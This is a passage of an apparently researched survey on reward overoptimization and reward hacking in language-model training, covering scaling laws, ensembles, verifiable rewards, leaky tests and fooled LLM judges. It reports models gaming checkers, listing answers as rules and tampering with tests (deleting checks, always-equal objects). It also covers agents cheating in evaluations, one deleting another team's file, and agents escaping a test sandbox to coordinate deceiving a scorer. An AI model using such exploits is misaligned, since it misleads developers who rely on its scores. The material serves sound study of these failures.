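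The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. If the user-rating signal was new in April, as OpenAI's second post indicates, it can't explain the sycophancy of the March version.

### Was it overoptimization?

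Lambert describes the incident as overoptimization and suspects that training pushed hardest on whichever reward was easiest to raise. The broad pattern fits overoptimization, since the measures OpenAI was watching looked good while the model got worse in a way they didn't capture.

However, OpenAI's posts don't show that the model improved at first and then got worse with further training, as the stricter sense of the word requires. They compare the finished update with an earlier model trained on a different mix of rewards, and include no measurements from partway through training. If the rewards were weighted wrongly from the start, the model could have become more sycophantic from the first step, and stopping sooner would only have made the fault milder. That would be closer to the misweighted proxies that Pan and colleagues built for their simulators.

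OpenAI could distinguish the two explanations by testing saved copies of the model from different stages of training for sycophancy and overall quality. If quality rose and then fell while the combined reward kept rising, the update was overoptimized. Retraining the model without the user-rating signal would show how much that signal contributed. OpenAI has published neither test, so the public evidence for a badly chosen mix of rewards is stronger than the evidence for overoptimization.

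## How far a reward model can be pushed: the overoptimization curve

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used smaller models from the GPT-3 family to make the kind of repeated quality measurements that are missing for GPT-4o. They wanted a formula that predicts how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before quality starts to fall.

### A large model in place of people

Asking people to judge every stage of every run would have cost too much. The team therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people, and proceeded in four steps:

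1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and the team labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons and kept a tenth aside for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.
4. They optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

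Because the gold model also supplied the labels, any gap between proxy and gold was grader error.

One instruction was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model is also an imperfect judge of riddles. Gold scores on single prompts are this erratic, but their average over many prompts rises smoothly and then falls as the proxy chooses from more responses.

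### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance. They set the starting model's average score to zero, so R below is the gain from optimization. For best-of-n sampling they found

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes how steeply the curve first rises, and β describes how strongly it then bends back down. The team fitted both to data separately for each method.

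For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. Setting it to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that distance. The gain falls back to zero about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

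Here is the best-of-n curve with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The first ten responses bring most of the gain, and nobody will sample enough of them to lose it all. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, its gain peaks at 1.8, at a KL divergence of about 20, and falls to zero at about 148.

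The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw, an infinite slope at d = 0, but the alternatives they tried were no better overall.

### What moves the peak

Developers can optimize further against a larger proxy before the true reward peaks. In the best-of-n runs, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In the reinforcement-learning runs, one value of α fitted every size, and β shrank as the proxy grew. The position of the peak in these runs depends exponentially on β, so small changes in β move it a lot. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 doubles the KL divergence at the peak.

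More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same ones did not.

The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Larger policies did exploit flawed rewards more in Pan and colleagues' simulators, but those policies differed in size by a factor of a hundred or more, compared with five here.

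Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested more policy sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the policies to write stories, with language-model judges as graders and a larger judge as the gold standard. With one of the judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the gold score peaked near the end of a run of about 460 steps for the two smallest policies, around step 320 for the 4-billion one and around step 130 for the 8-billion one. The earlier experiment measured KL divergence rather than steps, so the two don't strictly conflict, but the newer one gives some reason to doubt that policy size is harmless. Training with larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

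Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little to reduce overoptimization in their setup. It let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged, so it had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The evidence is mixed on whether a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts how far it can be pushed. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that it does, since proxies with equal test loss held up about equally well whatever their size. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs of stories than judges that gave only a verdict, but policies trained against the reasoning judges had lower peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The team also trained the two types of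 judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

### Luck, unfamiliar answers and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients using the variants of Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, optimization selects for lucky errors in the proxy score, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, and they attribute the gap between that line's slope and the lower α to regressional Goodhart. Causal Goodhart would look much the same in their data.

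"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of β to extremal Goodhart, because the policy starts writing responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. In related experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. On this reading, β is smaller for larger proxies because they score unfamiliar responses more accurately. This is plausible, but the experiments don't measure the effect separately.

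It also suggests a remedy, which is to keep the responses familiar by retraining the reward model. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each. One round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up k rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The extra term, βd log k, offsets some of the damage from β but does not change the regressional losses. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds add 2.5 to the original gain of 1.8. Taken literally, the formula lets every round reach a new peak, so k rounds could produce k times the peak gain of one round. Gao and colleagues say this must break down beyond some number of rounds. They also assume that α and β stay constant between rounds and that the distances from each round add up.

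*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds with small open models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the gains diminished after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The best method pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each round. With restarts, the distances don't accumulate across rounds, so this isn't a clean test of the formula.

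When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's policy, it did not recover after overoptimizing. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, a continuously trained policy did recover. This may be because Ibarz and colleagues collected labels throughout training, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for 6,000 steps against each frozen reward model.

Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas could break down once policies are capable enough for adversarial Goodhart. A gold score can also be misleadingly high. In an experiment described later, a policy trained against a reasoning judge fooled the gold judge too. The story-writing experiment produced a milder case. In one of the settings that Raychev and colleagues inspected, 94% of the stories a policy wrote when its gold score peaked began with the same line.

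### Several reward models at once

If reward models make different mistakes, several together should be harder for a policy to exploit than one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which set part of the initial parameters and the order of the data. In some runs the team also reversed a quarter of the labels, because human labellers disagree about that often.

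They combined the five scores in three ways. Suppose each of the five models gives one response 6 points, and another response gets 14, 5, 5, 5 and 5.

| Method | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 6.8 |
| Lowest score | 6 | 5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 6 | 0.3 |

The average still favours the response that one model overrates, while the other two, more cautious methods penalize it. Consistent with this, the cautious methods showed no overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, while averaging did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The KL penalty therefore looks more useful than it did in the 2022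 experiments, at least when combined with an ensemble.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces the rise and fall with a different family of models. It also gets a similar benefit with fewer computing resources than five models need, by using one reward model with three output layers.

An ensemble gives no protection where all its members are wrong in the same way. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that survived for this reason. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs, which makes their errors less alike, but the problem remained. An ensemble also can't correct a specification error, such as human labels that reward flattery, because all its members learn from the same labels.

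### The same curve without a reward model

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The policy also acts as an implicit reward model, whose score for a response depends on how much more probable that response has become than it was under the starting model.

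*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used DPO and two similar methods to train models to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and its verdicts served as the gold standard. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, models did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, hardly overoptimized under one of the methods.

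Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fits about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall, but are not enough to tell which formula describes it.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody sees C. A policy that writes A half the time and B the other half fits the labels perfectly, but so does one that always writes C. In practice, labellers see almost none of the possible responses. The labels don't justify a high implicit score for C, so this is grader error, as in the Atari near misses, but here the grader is part of the policy.

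### How much a set of labels can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

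The highest of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Best-of-n sampling selects responses this way, and its KL divergence K is close to log n, so its gain grows like √K. The paper proves that no other method can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations if true rewards follow a bell curve. The labels also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about the model's other possible responses, so even perfect use of the labels amounts to finding the best of 2M draws.

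To test this, the team used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. These peak scores followed √log M closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, where 1 is a perfect fit. But plain log M reached 0.990, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The data do clearly show that labels have steeply diminishing returns. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M grows by only 40%.

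The experiment is less informative about where one limit takes over from the other. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8, which is below log M for anything over 3,000 comparisons. By the short formula, K should then have been the limit and more labels should have stopped helping, but they continued to help. The full theorem multiplies M by the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This could explain the difference, but nobody knows that fraction for a real language model.

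The law predicts that the gold score plateaus rather than declines, because it only caps the gain, and the cap stops rising once K exceeds log M. The proof that developers can come close to this cap uses an ideal proxy that scores each response at its average true reward given the labels. For such a proxy, the expected gold score equals the expected proxy score, so allowing more KL divergence can never lower it.

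Aouad and colleagues warn that too large a KL budget risks overoptimization. The warning is sensible for real reward models, but it rests on earlier experiments, not on their theorem. Their own fits use only the peaks, so they don't describe what happens beyond them. The ideal proxy would give an average score to a response it had no information about, but a trained network may give it a very high score, and optimization can then lead to that response.

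### Rise and fall without learning

A hand-written proxy can produce the same curve. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a content recommendation website with four equally important goals: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers include only advertising revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because these are easier to measure.

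The following numbers are based on an invented starting point and an optimizer that treats the two measured values alike and the two omitted values alike.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the website loses a little diversity and gains a lot of revenue, which benefits everyone. After the second row, the lost diversity outweighs the added revenue, but the proxy keeps rising.

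Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits something valuable will eventually push true utility below any given level. Roughly, the conditions are that the omitted value can fall far enough and that gains elsewhere cannot compensate for it indefinitely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model and identifies conditions under which even a proxy that covers every attribute can be catastrophic.

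These are theorems about chosen cases, so they don't show how common the pattern is. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often it occurs by generating small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly drawn true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for practical systems.

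They also give a geometric explanation. A walker wants to go north but follows a compass that points 60 degrees too far east. Each step still takes her somewhat north until she reaches a wall running from north-west to south-east. The direction along the wall closest to her compass reading is south-east, so she follows the wall that way and moves back south. In the full account, north is the true reward and the compass is the proxy. The walker's position represents how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and the walls are the limits of what any policy can do. The larger the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the more likely it is that following the proxy along a wall will reduce the true reward.

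Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop optimizing safely, which a designer can use if they know the largest possible angle between the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward. The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every test they ran. Because it guards against the worst case, it often stopped too soon, and the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% depending on the environment.

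The Riverraid plane that Pan and colleagues trained on a misweighted formula also improved before it got worse. A gold score that rises and then falls can therefore result from either kind of error, whether the reward is hand-written or learned. Developers can learn more about which error they have by improving the grader and repeating the run. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more comparisons or a larger proxy raised the peak, because the fault lay in how the proxy generalized from correct labels. But on the imaginary website, perfectly accurate measurements of revenue and engagement would not change the peak.

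## Tests and answer checkers in language-model training

Developers can avoid overoptimizing a reward model by not using one. Many mathematics problems have a single correct answer, and developers can test code by running it. For tasks like these, they have gone back to hand-written graders.

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes the training. The model tried different approaches to mathematics and coding problems. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

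### Why DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning

Guo and colleagues' supplement lists three kinds of program that computed rewards by running code, matching answers or checking the format of the response. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models in this part of the training because, as *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT* explains, a policy can exploit loopholes in a learned reward function.

The overoptimization curve suggests why this mattered so much for R1. Guo and colleagues note that training a model to reason can take thousands of steps, during which the policy may move far from its starting point. DeepSeek also repeatedly reset the reference model in the KL penalty to the latest version of the policy, so the penalty limited how far the policy moved in each stretch of training but not in total. A frozen reward model would have had to score responses increasingly unlike those it was trained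 on, whereas a program that compares a number with a reference answer works the same way on familiar and unfamiliar responses.

Rules can't measure tact or helpfulness, so DeepSeek used learned rewards for general questions. According to BestHub's *How DeepSeek‑R1's Reinforcement Learning Redefined LLM Reasoning*, a summary of the Nature paper, one model scored the helpfulness of the final answer and another checked the whole output, including the reasoning, for harmful content. To avoid exploitation, DeepSeek added these rewards only in the last 400 steps of the second of two reinforcement-learning stages, which amounts to early stopping for the learned rewards alone.

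### Puzzles about trains

Answer checkers have loopholes too. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied one in the checker for a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car", and write it as a short logic program. The same rule can be written in many ways, so the checker tests the model's rule on the trains in the puzzle rather than comparing it with a reference solution. It accepts any rule that gets every direction right.

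A model can therefore pass by listing the answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound." GPT-5 once made such a list look like a rule by writing that a train is eastbound if it has any of several specific cars.

To separate rules from lists, Helff and colleagues checked each response again after renaming all the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works, but a list now uses names that no longer exist. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. The table shows some of their results on 1,000 puzzles, 250 of them in the hardest group.

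| Model | Hardest puzzles solved after renaming | Shortcuts on the hardest puzzles | Shortcuts on all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

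Models mostly took shortcuts on puzzles that were hard for them. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, did so on nearly three-quarters of the hardest group. Letting GPT-5 mini reason for longer made it solve more puzzles legitimately but also take more shortcuts. In the traffic simulator, larger policies exploited the reward more. Capability has a less simple effect here, because a stronger model can find more loopholes but also needs them less.

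Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with verifiable rewards take these shortcuts, since the GPT-4 models and the Ministral family never did. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models took no shortcuts despite being trained with verifiable rewards. One useful contrast is between OLMo-3 32B, which took no shortcuts, and OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of this training and took 13.

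Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a training experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renaming check. For the copy trained with the original checker, scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. Its score under the original checker then kept climbing while its score under the renaming check levelled off, and by the end the two were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with the renaming check, the gap stayed close to zero.

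The original checker ran as written, but it tested for correct directions when the designers wanted a general rule. This was a specification error, and rewriting the program fixed it. The new program still has a gap, because a "rule" that fully described the physical features of every eastbound train, car by car, would still pass after renaming, and the experiment would not have counted it as a shortcut.

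### Tests that let wrong programs through

A test suite can reward wrong code because it contains too few tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution.

A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so training reinforces that program as strongly as a correct one. If a grader instead reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, a correct program receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours the correct program. Zhang cites experiments in which models tolerated up to 15% of such random noise with little loss.

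Zhang tested how much harm this does, registering the design and main analyses in advance. He trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python exercises. In one set of runs, the model earned the reward when its program passed the exercise's original tests, about three per exercise. In the other, the program had to pass a different set of about 105 automatically generated tests. The two sets of runs were otherwise identical.

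After 400 steps, the models trained on the larger test sets did only 0.20 percentage points better on new exercises, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points. The original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but this had no measurable effect on what the models could do. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that, in theory, a verifier's errors can make the reward rise while performance falls, but in Zhang's experiment performance improved in both sets of runs.

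The larger test sets can also misjudge programs, so Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which the original tests rewarded a program that the larger set rejected. By his main estimate, the program was wrong in about 48% of these cases, and the rest reflected quirks of the test suites. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

The wrong programs were about as common in the first few steps as later, and the models already wrote the same ones before training. Zhang therefore thinks that training was selecting mistakes the models already made, rather than teaching them to exploit the tests. A wrong program that passed scored no higher than a correct one, which may be why the wrong ones didn't become more common. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training.

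Before training, Zhang sampled only 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and noted which ones passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Exercises with more of these wrong programs also tended to reward wrong programs more often during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could use this check to decide which exercises need more tests.

### Attacking the tests

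The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment look like honest attempts. In other cases, models interfere with the grading itself. Helff and colleagues list several methods found in earlier research, such as overwriting the tests, deleting the lines that check the output, replacing the scoring function while it runs, or ending the program before a test can fail. More subtly, when a test checks whether the program's output equals the expected value, the program can return an object built to count as equal to everything.

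*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) studied such test-passing shortcuts in the kind of training that Anthropic, where the work was done, uses for its real models. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the reward hacking generalized into broader misalignment, meaning that the models also misbehaved in ways unrelated to passing tests.

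EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows that models don't always learn such exploits. The research group, which works with open models, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader, some of which could be fooled by inserting a particular string in a comment. Each problem also had a secure grader, so the difference between the two scores measured the hacking. The problem descriptions even contained hints, disguised as specifications or error messages.

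The team tried many variations of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for some. In one run, the gap between the graders grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that growth overstates the hacking, because many apparent exploits were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that the weak tests missed, like those Zhang studied.

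EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to cheat, each finding about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS cheated more readily, exploiting about 25% of cases compared with less than 5% for Qwen.

*Wrong the Same Way* describes two competing accounts in the literature, one in which a model inherits any hacking from its state before reinforcement learning and another in which reinforcement learning amplifies it. The experiments above are compatible with both, because training can only amplify what the model already does at least occasionally. If a model tries an exploit once in 10,000 responses, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight responses will contain it, and most training steps will not reinforce it. The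 faulty programs in Zhang's exercises were common from the start, but the lists of trains must have been rare at first, since the gap between the two checks took about 250 steps to appear. *Wrong the Same Way* also cites work by Khalifa and colleagues in which reinforcement learning amplified hacking that was present only as a trace in the model's earlier training data.

### Cheating rates in 2026

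Several groups now test how often finished models cheat on tasks. These tests don't examine the reward used in training, so a high rate of cheating doesn't show that a model learned to cheat from a faulty grader.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates below for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's page, and the others come from Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a news report on the results.

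| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than fooling a scorer. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

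Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games to learn what makes cheating more or less common (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*). In single-player games such as Wordle, the agent could open files containing the hidden solution or buggy source code. A program recorded every use of a planted exploit, so nobody had to judge whether the agent had cheated. Across 12 models and all the games, the average cheating rate was 17.2%.

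Harder games led to more cheating in most of the models and games tested. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder, for example, by allowing fewer guesses. An agent that had cheated once was very likely to cheat again in later games if it still had the earlier ones in memory. Telling agents to follow the rules reduced cheating, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further, though not to zero. Threatening to replace an agent if it lost made little difference overall, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less when threatened.

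How often a model used one exploit was a poor predictor of how often it used another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of trials but tampered with them in 5.7%. A single average like Gray Swan's can hide such differences.

Seeing a teammate cheat can also lead an agent to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat.

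### When the policy can read the code

The policies controlling the boat and the robot arm found their loopholes by trial and error. They could not read their scoring rules and could affect their scores only by moving in a simulated world. A language model trained to write software can read the tests if it has access to them, work out what they fail to check, and sometimes edit them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes agents that write the expected answers directly into their programs and explicitly reason about fooling the grader. It cites an analysis by Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

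A model that can reason its way to an exploit may find a loophole early in training that random trials would almost never reach. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. This happened during an evaluation, but developers also use this kind of scoring program in training.

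Editing the tests also causes a kind of error that was impossible with the boat's scoring rule. If a policy deletes a failing test, the score no longer matches what the designers' original grader would have given. This is a grader error, even though people wrote the whole original grader. Developers can prevent it by running the tests where the policy can't change them, but a suite of three weak tests will still accept the same wrong programs even when it is protected.

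## A judge that accepted answers with nothing in them

Answer checkers can also reject correct answers, as when one treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that common checkers for mathematics rejected an average of 14% of correct responses, and a larger share when a stronger model had written them. Having a small language model re-examine the rejected answers raised the policy's average test score by 2.3 points. A language model is a more flexible checker, but it also introduces a new kind of mistake.

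### The run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions, using a model ten times larger, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. During training, the smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or word fragments), while the KL divergence surged. The team then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. In 94% of cases, it wrote only a two-word heading announcing a thought process. Most of the other responses were promises to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of all these responses correct.

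The judge received the reference answer every time, so it only had to find the final answer in the response and decide whether the two meant the same. A bare heading has no final answer, so the judge should always reject it.

The run included a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. If the starting model wrote the bare heading once in a million tries, a policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of about 13.8 from the starting model. The penalty would subtract 0.14 points, while a yes from the judge would add 1 point (ignoring the team's rescaling of rewards).

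### Why a false yes is enough

Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy answers 40% of questions correctly and the judge accepts the bare heading on 67%. An honest attempt then earns 0.40 on average and the heading earns 0.67, so training favours the heading even though the judge rejects it a third of the time. Wrongly rejecting a good response wastes that response, but it doesn't give the policy a new way to earn reward without answering.

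The heading also fools the judge on any question, so each time the judge wrongly accepts it, training reinforces the same few words. By contrast, a wrong program in Zhang's coding exercises could pass only the exercise it was written for.

The policy still has to write the heading on its own before training can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which empty answer a policy would adopt first by multiplying how often it wrote each one by how often the judge accepted it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against seven judges. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they first fine-tuned it to produce 14 kinds at chosen rates. In 12 of the main runs the policy began exploiting the judge, and each time it started with the answer that had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone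 predicted the first answer adopted in only six of the 12.

All of this happened on hard questions, where an empty answer is often the only one the judge accepts. The group arithmetic described earlier gives the only accepted response in a group of eight an adjusted score of about +2.6. When six of the eight are accepted, each of them gets about +0.6.

The policy in the collapsed run didn't need such fine-tuning. Worked solutions often open with a heading or a promise to go step by step, so the policy probably only had to stop writing after the opening.

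### Ten empty answers, five benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues then tested a dozen judges with ten responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six opening phrases, including the word "Solution" in four languages. The questions came from five benchmarks, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general knowledge. None of the ten responses contains an answer, so a judge that marks any of them correct has produced a false positive.

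| Judge | False positives for the two-word heading, multi-subject questions | Average for all ten responses, five benchmarks | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 12.4% | 57.7% |

Claude 4 accepted a blank space as an answer on 57.7% of the questions in one mathematics benchmark, although it looks nearly immune in the first column. Testing a judge with one phrase on one set of questions is a poor way to predict how it will treat other phrases.

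An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. On normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with people's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But normal responses nearly always contain an answer, so testing on them doesn't show how a judge handles responses without one. Training moved the policy to responses without answers, which makes this another case of extremal Goodhart.

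Newer judges do better on these phrases, though not reliably. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted the heading on 1.5% of 471 mathematics problems and almost never accepted anything else the researchers tried. Qwen3.6-35B, also released in 2026, accepted the heading on 3.2% but a single punctuation mark on 84.7%.

### Larger judges, more votes and a shorter prompt

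Making the judge larger did not reliably reduce false positives. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the fewest false positives, but its verdicts barely agreed with people's. False positives rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

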